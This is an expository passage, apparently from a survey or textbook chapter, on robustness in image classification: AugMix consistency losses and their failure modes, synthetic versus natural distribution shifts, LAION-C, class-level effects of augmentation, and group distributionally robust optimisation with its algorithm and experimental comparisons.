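### Spurious features that no augmentation changes

Consider a Waterbirds classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background. It gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on water and 0.05 on land, in line with the training data. Such a classifier has the form $f(x)=g(b(x))$, where $b(x)$ is either water or land. AugMix's operations alter the pixels of the background, but a rotated or posterised lake still looks like water, so $b(T(x))=b(x)$ for every augmentation $T$. The predictions for an image and its two copies are therefore identical:

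$$p_1=g(b(T_1(x)))=g(b(x))=p_0,\qquad p_2=g(b(T_2(x)))=p_0.$$

The JS loss is then 0 for every image, so raising $\lambda$ makes no difference. Only the cross-entropy remains, and it averages about 0.20 nats on the training images. In the test images, the background matches the bird only half the time, so the classifier is right half the time and its cross-entropy is 1.52 nats. The JS loss is still 0 on these images, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

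The loss can even be lower for a classifier that uses the background than for one that uses the bird. Suppose a second classifier uses only the bird and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the original, but 0.9 and 0.8 on two copies in which the bird is harder to make out. Its JS divergence is about 0.039. With $\lambda=10$, its total loss is 0.40, twice that of the background classifier. Further training may make the bird classifier stable enough to reach the lower loss, since the bird predicts the label better than the background does. But an operation that distorts the shape of a beak barely changes a large area of water, so the penalty is initially larger for the bird classifier.

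Changing the background remedies this. If a copy shows the same bird on the opposite background, the background classifier predicts (0.95, 0.05) for one image and (0.05, 0.95) for the other, and the JS divergence between them is 0.49. In the ImageNet-9 experiment by Huang and colleagues, copies with random backgrounds had this effect. But making those copies required someone to suspect that the model relied on the background and to be able to cut out the objects.

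### Augmentations that change the label or erase the object

Augmentation can make an image look like a member of another class. Hendrycks and colleagues call this manifold intrusion, a term from earlier work on mixup. In their example, replacing the colours in a photograph of a bird with those of another image can make the bird look like a different species. AugMix does not use this operation, but they warn that the choice of operations needs care.

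A simple case shows why a consistency loss can make the damage worse. Suppose species A and B are equally common and differ only in colour, and the augmentation recolours every photograph of A to look like B. Let $q$ be the probability the network assigns to species A when given an original photograph of A, and $r$ the probability it assigns to species A when given any photograph that looks like B.

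If the copies keep their labels and there is no penalty, half of the B-like images carry the label A and half carry the label B. The best the network can do is $r=0.5$. The originals of A are unaffected, and $q$ can still reach 1. A strict consistency requirement forces $q=r$, so the network has to give the same answer for both species. The average cross-entropy on the originals is then

$$-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log(1-q),$$

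which is lowest at $q=0.5$, so the network is reduced to guessing between the two species. If 75% of the photographs show A, the best value is $q=0.75$ and the network labels every bird as A. A finite $\lambda$ gives a compromise between the two extremes. The dialogue experiment by Huang and colleagues, where a KL penalty did worse than no augmentation at all, is a practical example of the same conflict.

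An augmentation can also remove the features that identify the object. For example, a tight crop of a waterbird photograph may contain only water. The consistency loss penalises the network for making different predictions for the crop and the whole photograph. The network can reduce this loss by becoming less certain about the photograph or by predicting the label from the water, which strengthens its reliance on a spurious feature.

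The argument that such failures can happen is stronger than the evidence on how often they do. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying AugMix on top of mixup raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggested manifold intrusion as a possible reason but did not test it.

Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, try to filter out the harmful copies. For each training image, they make a mild copy (a flip, a crop and a slight change of colour) and a much stronger one. They also keep a running average of the network's weights, which gives a second, more stable network. A copy's score is

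$$R=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{current}}-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{averaged}},$$

where the two losses come from the current and the averaged network, and $\lambda$ here balances the two terms. Training uses the strong copy if it scores at least as high as the mild one. The score favours copies that the current network finds difficult but the averaged network still classifies correctly.

For example, suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and the mild copy has losses of 0.3 and 0.2, which give a score of 0.05. A strong copy with losses of 1.2 and 0.4 scores 0.40, so training uses the strong copy. A copy in which the object has become unrecognisable might have losses of 2.5 and 2.6. It scores −0.05, so training uses the mild copy instead.

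Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested this on five collections of images from several domains, such as photographs and sketches, holding out one domain at a time. Strengthening the augmentations without a filter raised average accuracy on unseen domains from 64.7% to 65.0%, but lowered it on the training domains from 84.4% to 84.0%. With the filter, accuracy was 65.2% on unseen domains and 84.5% on training domains. The filter recovered the accuracy lost on the training domains, but its benefit on unseen domains was within the variation between runs. A variant reached 67.0% on unseen domains, but it also used the averaged network for the final predictions, which often helps by itself.

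The filter also depends on a network that is still in training. If that network classifies birds by their background, a copy that has lost the bird but kept the water will have a low loss, so the score won't show that the copy is bad.

The safe strength of augmentation varies by dataset. RandAugment, a standard set of random operations, reduced accuracy on wildlife camera photographs taken at new locations from 47.8% to 44.7%, although it helped on three of the other four datasets. Colour changes can also reduce performance on microscope images of cells.

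### Test corruptions that resemble the augmentations

Even when every altered image keeps its correct label, the resulting robustness may be narrow. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 everyday categories. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion, but often did no better than an ordinary network on others. To a person, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance (6.25%) on uniform noise.

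Training on more distortions did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on everything they had trained on, but scored only about 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

These networks had no consistency loss, and each training image received only one type of distortion. The uniform noise test was also severe, because Geirhos and colleagues first converted the images to grey and cut their contrast to 30%. AugMix mixes augmentations at random partly in response to this result.

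AugMix leaves out the test corruptions, but its operations may still produce images that resemble them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out that averaging several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. On CIFAR-10, they found that augmentations that move and rotate images improved accuracy under motion blur, while colour augmentations did not.

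To measure such resemblances, they describe each image transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images:

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb E_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is that layer's output for image $x$. They then draw a large sample $A$ of augmentations and find the one closest to the average effect of the corruption $c$:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\phi(a)-\mathbb E_c[\phi(c)]\big\|.$$

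The minimum distance is a better measure here than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images fell almost to zero.

They then trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic operations from AugMix. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally gave lower error. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

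If the augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions of a different kind. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network trained with only basic augmentation would have about the same error on both sets, and they fixed the selection procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. The errors below are averages, not divided by AlexNet's. The last column shows how much of each method's improvement over basic augmentation remained on the new set.

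| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

DeepAugment changes a neural network's internal representation of an image rather than changing the pixels directly. AugMix and the noise patches gave almost equal improvements on ImageNet-C, 8.9 and 8.8 points, but on unfamiliar corruptions AugMix kept 5.3 points of its improvement and the noise patches kept 1.1. This fits the idea that a broader range of augmentations is more likely to include something similar to an unfamiliar corruption.

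The new corruptions do not seem harder in general, since five networks whose accuracy came mainly from other things, such as architecture or more training data, showed no consistent decline. But the averages depend heavily on which corruptions are in the set. AugMix reduced the error on one type of noise from 68.6% to 43.2% but barely changed the error on images covered in bright or dark sparkles. Without that noise and a checkerboard pattern, its advantage over basic augmentation would have been 3.1 points instead of 5.3.

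AugMix provides some robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, though less than its ImageNet-C results suggest. This comparison does not vary the consistency loss separately, so it does not show whether the loss extends the gains to more kinds of corruption or only makes them larger.

### Whether clean and altered images share features

A consistency loss is meant to make the network rely on features that clean and altered images share, but equal outputs do not guarantee this. The network could process the two kinds of image differently and make the results match only at the end.

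Piratla and Shankar (2020), in *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, looked for such separate processing in networks trained with AugMix. They trained a linear classifier to tell from a network's activations whether the input was clean or altered. Using activations from the last hidden layer, the classifier was right 50% to 55% of the time, close to random guessing. Using those from one layer earlier, it was right about 77% of the time for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 85% for a Wide ResNet and 100% for a third architecture on the CIFAR datasets.

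Piratla and Shankar conclude that the network shares little between the two kinds of image until its final layers. They may be right, but the test shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a class. Any network must receive the information at the input and discard it somewhere.

Their second test bears more directly on classification. They fitted one linear classifier to the last hidden layer for clean images and another for altered ones, then split the weights of each into a common part $w_c$ and a multiple of a specialised part $w_s$:

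$$w_{\text{clean}}=w_c+\gamma_{\text{clean}}w_s,\qquad w_{\text{aug}}=w_c+\gamma_{\text{aug}}w_s,\qquad w_c\perp w_s.$$

The specialised part would be close to zero if both kinds of image supported the same classifier, but its size was between 0.2 and 0.6 of the common part. When Piratla and Shankar kept only the common part, the mean corruption error got worse, so the specialised part was not simply a defect. They suggest that removing the specialised part during training might work better.

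They also tested the networks on the distortions used in training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 71.2% on clean images, 69.9% on ordinary AugMix images and 65.4% when they left out the final blending with the original. Without that blending, raising the severity from 3 to 5, on a scale that goes up to 10, reduced accuracy to 61.4%. Some decline is inevitable when an image loses detail, and they give no comparison with networks trained in other ways. Still, a network trained with AugMix remains somewhat sensitive even to AugMix's own operations.

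### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are synthetic, whereas the shifts in real use often come from different photographers, places or objects. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including several datasets of unmodified images.

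A more accurate network usually does better on a shifted dataset too, even if nothing has made it more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to the standard models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted data from the accuracy on the ordinary test set. They call the excess over this curve effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

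If standard networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 64% on a shifted dataset, a network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the shifted dataset has an effective robustness of 2 points.

One of the natural test sets was ImageNetV2, which was made by repeating the procedure used to collect ImageNet's original test images. Many models had high effective robustness to image corruptions but almost none on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was 0.24, so either explained only about 6% of the variation in the other. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was a better predictor than robustness to most other corruptions, but training on these two produced little effective robustness to the changes of dataset.

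Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. The best such model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

A network can have positive effective robustness and still be the worse choice. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames, networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were more consistent than their accuracy would predict. But they were so much less accurate to begin with that they scored 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than comparable networks without such training. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for higher accuracy under the shift as well as a positive $\rho$.

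*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), by Hendrycks, Basart and others, reached a more favourable conclusion. It introduced DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. DeepAugment improved accuracy on these images, so a synthetic augmentation did help with a shift in real images. However, the paper also found that methods which helped with changes in texture did not help with some other shifts, such as geography.

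Taori and colleagues confirmed the main result with their own measure, effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with AugMix scored 11.2 points, while some models trained on extra data scored up to 29.1 and one trained on adversarial examples scored 22.7.

The two papers therefore disagree more about which shifts are representative than about the measurements. A painting differs from a photograph mainly in texture and colour, which DeepAugment also changes. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, and no image operation obviously reproduces how they differ from the original test set. Mintun and colleagues similarly propose that robustness carries over when the synthetic and natural changes resemble each other, but they did not test this on natural data. If they are right, no single synthetic score can predict performance on all natural shifts, and an augmentation is worth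 using only if it imitates the shift the network is likely to face.

### Web-trained models and LAION-C

The results so far come mostly from networks trained on ImageNet, but some larger models are much more robust. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were more robust than standard networks to nearly every distortion they tested. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared 19 people with 58 vision models on LAION-C, their benchmark of artificial distortions. The best model scored 67.5% and the best human observer 55.2%, even though people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, up from 0.2 seconds in the 2018 experiments. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images.

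The best models must therefore have learned something more general than how to handle noise and blur from the web. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because these models also differ from the ResNet-50 in size, architecture and training method. A medium-sized model trained with strong augmentation on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, and a model of similar size pre-trained on LAION scored 36.4%. Web data alone is evidently not enough, but these two models also divide images into patches of different sizes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of augmentation either.

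ImageNet-C is still somewhat informative for these models. Among 40 that scored at least 60% on it, its Kendall rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests.

Li and colleagues also repeated, at a new scale, the old finding that training on a known distortion works very well. They fine-tuned a large web-trained model on ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions applied. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on images redrawn as vertical lines. Because of this, they ask others not to use LAION-C for training.

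A model may also score well by using the wrong features. One of the distortions covers a picture with small patches from other pictures, which at the highest severity hide about 92% of the object on average. The best model scored 53.4% across all severities of this distortion, against 35.7% for the best human. Li and colleagues suggest that models succeed partly by using the visible background. This makes them robust to the patches, but they would fail if the background stopped matching the object.

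Augmentation remains common despite these changes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on making networks robust to corruptions, calls it a dominant direction and says it consistently improves robustness.

### Losses on individual classes

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while greatly reducing accuracy on some classes. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reports that adding random crops to the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet reduced its accuracy on the class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, this 22-point loss lowers the average by only 0.022 points, which small gains on other classes easily outweigh.

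The example of the two bird species suggests how this can happen. When an augmentation removes the difference between two classes, the network tends to give both the more common label, so accuracy rises for that class and falls for the other. Cropping an image of a spider could have a similar effect if it removes the part that distinguishes the spider from a related species.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, examined the classes whose accuracy fell under augmentation, using improved labels that allow several correct answers per image. Most of these classes were ambiguous, often appeared in the same picture as another class, or differed from another class only in fine details. Many of the reported drops in accuracy arose partly because the original labels counted a reasonable answer as wrong. Others came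 from real confusion between classes, and adjusting the augmentation for those classes reduced them.

Both studies concern augmentation in general, not consistency losses. Hendrycks and colleagues report AugMix's results for each corruption but not for each class, so its effect on individual classes is unknown. Tuning the augmentation strength for average accuracy on a validation set does not prevent accuracy from falling on individual classes, because the setting with the best average may be the one that lowers accuracy on one class.

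## How reweighting towards the worst group works

A model can have a low average loss and still have a large loss on a small part of the data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, specified by the researcher, that the model might encounter in use.

### From an average to a worst case

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model, and let the uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$ contain the distributions to guard against. The DRO objective is

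$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

ERM is the special case in which the training distribution is the only member of $\mathcal Q$. A larger $\mathcal Q$ covers more shifts, but the model may do worse on each of them because the same parameters have to work for all of them.

One common choice, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats in general form, is every distribution within a fixed divergence $r$ of the training distribution $\hat P$:

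$$\mathcal Q=\{Q:\;D_\phi(Q,\hat P)\le r\}.$$

The KL divergence is one example of $D_\phi$. A set of this kind needs no group labels, but it can include strange distributions. Suppose 5% of the training examples belong to a minority group. The distribution containing only this group has a KL divergence of $\log 20\approx 3.0$ from the training distribution. A set just large enough to include it also includes every distribution that spreads its weight evenly over any other 5% of the examples. The worst of these puts its weight on the 5% with the highest losses, which might be mostly mislabelled or unreadable images. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad uncertainty sets can make a model too pessimistic in this way.

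Group DRO uses a narrower set. If the training data consist of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, the uncertainty set contains only their mixtures:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\;q_g\ge 0,\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}.$$

The groups' shares can change in any way, while the examples within each group keep their training distribution. In Waterbirds, images of waterbirds on land could rise from 1.2% to 100% of the data, but the mix of species among them would stay the same.

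### Why the worst mixture is a single group

There are infinitely many mixtures, but finding the worst one is easy. If $R_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$, the expected loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_gR_g(\theta)$. This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the worst group has all the weight. Therefore

$$\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^m q_gR_g(\theta)=\max_{g}R_g(\theta).$$

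For example, suppose the majority group has a loss of 0.1 and the minority group has a loss of 1.5. If the minority's share is $q$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-q)+1.5q=0.1+1.4q$. At the training share of 5%, the expected loss is 0.17, which is the value of the ERM objective. It rises with $q$ and reaches 1.5, the value of the group DRO objective, when every example comes from the minority.

The two objectives can rank models differently. A second model with losses of 0.3 on the majority and 0.4 on the minority has an ERM objective of 0.305 and a group DRO objective of 0.4, so it is worse than the original model under ERM but better under group DRO. While the minority's loss is 0.4, reducing the majority's loss from 0.3 to 0.1 doesn't improve the group DRO objective, so training with group DRO can lower average accuracy.

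### The algorithm

The obvious way to minimise the maximum is to train only on whichever group currently has the highest loss. An earlier group DRO algorithm selected the worst group at each step like this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and change the weights gradually. The weights can start equal, and each training step then works as follows:

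1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for all groups, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of its loss: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with a gradient scaled by the weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

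Since every group is equally likely in step 1, the average update points in the direction that reduces $\sum_g q_gR_g(\theta)$. The extra bookkeeping changes the running time by less than 5%, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies group DRO to medical scans from several centres, updates every group's weight after each batch, with a step size of 0.01. A group with no examples in the batch counts as having zero loss, so its weight falls slightly. This could matter for very rare groups. For example, a random batch of 128 Waterbirds images would contain no waterbird on land about 22% of the time. Sampling the groups equally makes such batches much rarer.

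Take the two groups with losses of 0.1 and 1.5 again, with equal starting weights and a step size of 0.01, and update both groups at each step. The first update multiplies the majority's weight by $e^{0.001}$ and the minority's by $e^{0.015}$. After renormalisation, the weights are 0.4965 and 0.5035. If the losses stayed fixed, the ratio of the minority's weight to the majority's after 100 steps would be

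$$\frac{q_{\text{minority}}}{q_{\text{majority}}}=\exp\big(0.01\times(1.5-0.1)\times100\big)=e^{1.4}\approx4.06,$$

so the minority's weight would be $4.06/5.06\approx0.80$. It would reach 0.94 after 200 steps. Updating one randomly chosen group per step would take about twice as long.

During real training, the model fits the minority better as that group's weight grows, so the group's loss falls. But the weights depend on the accumulated losses, so they adjust with a delay. If the minority's loss fell to 0.3 after those 100 steps and the majority's rose to 0.5, the weights would need another 700 steps to become equal again. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the weights more sensitive to noise in the losses.

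For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. After $T$ steps, the expected gap for the average of the parameters over training is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where the constants $B$ bound the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps, and the bound grows a little faster than the number of groups. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) improves on the convergence rate by analysing training as a game between one player who sets the model's parameters and another who sets the group weights. It also reports that step sizes which shrink during training make the algorithm more stable and often work better than constant ones. Neither guarantee covers neural networks, whose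 losses are not convex in their parameters, although the algorithm does work on them in experiments.

If one group's loss stays above the others, its weight keeps growing towards 1 and the other groups have almost no effect on training. To prevent this in the CT scan classifier, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* adds a KL penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. The paper states that the method approaches ERM as the penalty becomes very strong, but this is true only if the groups are the same size. Otherwise, equal group weights give each example in a small group more weight than ERM does.

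### Fixed weights and group DRO

Equal group weights are the usual alternative to group DRO. Each example gets a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of its group and stays fixed during training. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, each minority example counts 19 times as much as a majority example. If the groups' average losses are 0.1 and 1.5, the objective is the average of the two, 0.8.

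Inverse-size weighting sets weights by group size, whereas group DRO sets them by loss. Inverse-size weighting gives each example in a small, easy group a large fixed weight, but group DRO soon shifts weight to harder groups. If two groups are the same size but one is harder, inverse-size weighting is the same as ERM, while group DRO gives more weight to the harder group.

A small convex problem shows when fixed weights can give the same model as group DRO. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, with a majority loss of $\theta^2$ and a minority loss of $(\theta-1)^2+0.2$. The 0.2 represents noise that no value of $\theta$ can remove. If the minority's weight is $q$, the weighted loss is lowest at $\theta=q$.

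| Majority and minority weights | Best $\theta$ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 (ERM) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.1025 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (inverse group size) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last row is the group DRO solution, because moving $\theta$ in either direction from 0.6 raises one of the two losses. Fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore give the same model as group DRO.

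Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist whenever the loss is continuous and convex and the sets of models and distributions are convex and compact. Under these conditions, the minimum over models of the maximum loss over distributions equals the maximum over distributions of the minimum loss over models. Call this value $v$, and let $Q^*$ be a distribution for which the lowest attainable loss is $v$. The DRO solution has a loss of at most $v$ on every distribution in the set, including $Q^*$. No model can have a loss below $v$ on $Q^*$, so the DRO solution also minimises the loss on $Q^*$.

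The result can fail for non-convex losses. The counterexample by Sagawa and colleagues has two equally common data points and one parameter. A version with three candidate models shows how it works:

| Model | Loss on first point | Loss on second point | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

DRO selects C, but no fixed weights do. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1, the weighted losses are $w_2$ for A, $w_1$ for B and 0.6 for C. The smaller weight is at most 0.5, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. If the loss were convex, this could not happen, because a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point and would be better than C under DRO too.

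The counterexample may matter little for neural networks, even though their losses are non-convex. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that under mild conditions a local minimum of the DRO objective is always a stationary point of some weighted loss. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, but the point could be a maximum of the weighted loss instead of a minimum. They argue that this is unlikely in large networks, where the loss is almost flat in most directions and curves upwards in a few. They also show that when the point is not a minimum of the weighted loss, algorithms that alternate between updating the weights and updating the model fail to find it. They conclude that such an algorithm differs little in practice from training with well-chosen fixed weights.

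Those weights are hard to choose. In the convex example, the right weight for the minority was 0.6, which one could not have inferred from the group sizes. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding the weights requires solving the DRO problem itself. Group DRO therefore has a practical advantage even if Słowik and Bottou are right, because it searches for the weights during training.

### Worst-group accuracy in experiments

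Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, fixed weights and group DRO on their three datasets. To apply the fixed weights, they sampled all groups equally often instead of multiplying the losses, because an earlier study had found this more effective. They allowed weight penalties and early stopping for all methods, since group DRO loses most of its advantage when a network fits all its training data.

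| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: fixed weights | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: fixed weights | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, fixed weights account for most of the improvement over ERM. Group DRO adds another 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but these gains are only about 2 and 1.5 times the statistical uncertainty of the difference, respectively. That uncertainty reflects the number of test examples and doesn't include variation between training runs. The difference is much clearer on MultiNLI, where fixed weights do slightly worse than ERM and group DRO does 11.3 points better.

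Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Waterbirds on land are so rare that a gain of 27.7 points on them would add only 0.3 points to the average, and small losses on the large groups outweigh this. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the rare groups will be when the model is used.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 50 random hyperparameter combinations per method and five runs of each. They added the CivilComments dataset, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and mentions of identity groups are a spurious feature. The table shows worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over runs.

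| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 87.1 ± 3.4% |
| CelebA | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 69.6 ± 1.0% | 78.0 ± 0.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.3 ± 2.0% | 72.0 ± 1.9% | 69.9 ± 1.2% |

ERM did far better here than in the original comparison, by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA, probably because Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size, and selected every model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. Part of group DRO's apparent advantage therefore came from how the networks were tuned. Among the methods that use group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI.

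Both comparisons agree about MultiNLI, and the papers offer two explanations. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that fixed weights overemphasise the rarest group at the cost of the others. Over their three training epochs, sampling the six groups equally would show the model each of the 1,521 examples of entailment with negation about 68 times, and each example from the largest group between one and two times on average. Idrissi and colleagues propose that the spurious correlation is too mild to justify such strong measures, as only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word. Balancing the groups removes the correlation but makes much less use of the majority examples, whereas group DRO can settle on milder weights. The two explanations are compatible, but neither paper tests them directly, for example by training with intermediate fixed weights.

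Large weights also reduce the information a training set provides. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that weighting can increase the variance of the estimated loss enough to make performance worse. A standard approximation for the effective number of examples is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. With equal group weights, this gives about 650 for the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Putting all the weight on waterbirds on land would reduce it to 56.

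### Adjusting for group size and difficulty

A low training loss on 56 images is weaker evidence of a low test loss than the same training loss on 3,498 images. In a group DRO model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds with a strong weight penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore add an allowance for overfitting to each group's training loss $\hat R_g$:

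$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\left\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, the allowance is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. If training makes the two adjusted losses equal, the training loss of the small group will be about 0.23 below that of the large one.

The allowance does not depend on $\theta$, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged. It affects training only by raising the weights of small groups. In ERM it would add the same constant to every model's loss, so it would not affect training.

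On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has 1,387 examples, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and the average hardly changed. Setting $C=2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set. At $C=4$, accuracy rose on the small groups and fell on the large ones.

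Groups can also differ in how low their loss can go. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose images come from bad cameras. Its loss remains the highest whatever the model does, so group DRO makes small improvements on these images even when that leads to large losses on other groups. They propose subtracting a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum. One choice for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that a model trained for that group alone can reach.

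In the convex example, these constants are 0 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. The solution moves from $\theta=0.6$ to $\theta=0.5$, where each group's loss is 0.25 above its own minimum. Equal fixed weights give the same solution. Słowik and Bottou prove that, in general, a local minimum of any weighted loss is also a local minimum of the DRO objective for some choice of constants. Anyone who chooses fixed weights is therefore implicitly deciding which differences between groups are acceptable.

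### What no set of weights can represent

Giving each training example $z$ a non-negative weight $w(z)$ changes the training distribution $P$ to

$$Q(z)=\frac{w(z)P(z)}{\sum_{z'}w(z')P(z')}.$$

If $P(z)=0$, then $Q(z)=0$ for any finite weights, so no reweighting of Waterbirds can produce a bird on snow. Group DRO has the same limit because a mixture of groups contains only examples from those groups, and a group with no examples has no training loss to include in the maximum. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives the medical example that weighting can correct for having too few women in the training data, but not for having none.

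Switching to a KL-based uncertainty set does not help. The KL divergence from $P$ is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to something $P$ never produces, so no finite radius includes it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows that a wider class of divergences has this property. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A set based on this distance can include new inputs near the training examples, but the method then alters inputs as well as reweighting them. Also, if the distance compares pixels, a snowy background is far from a lake.

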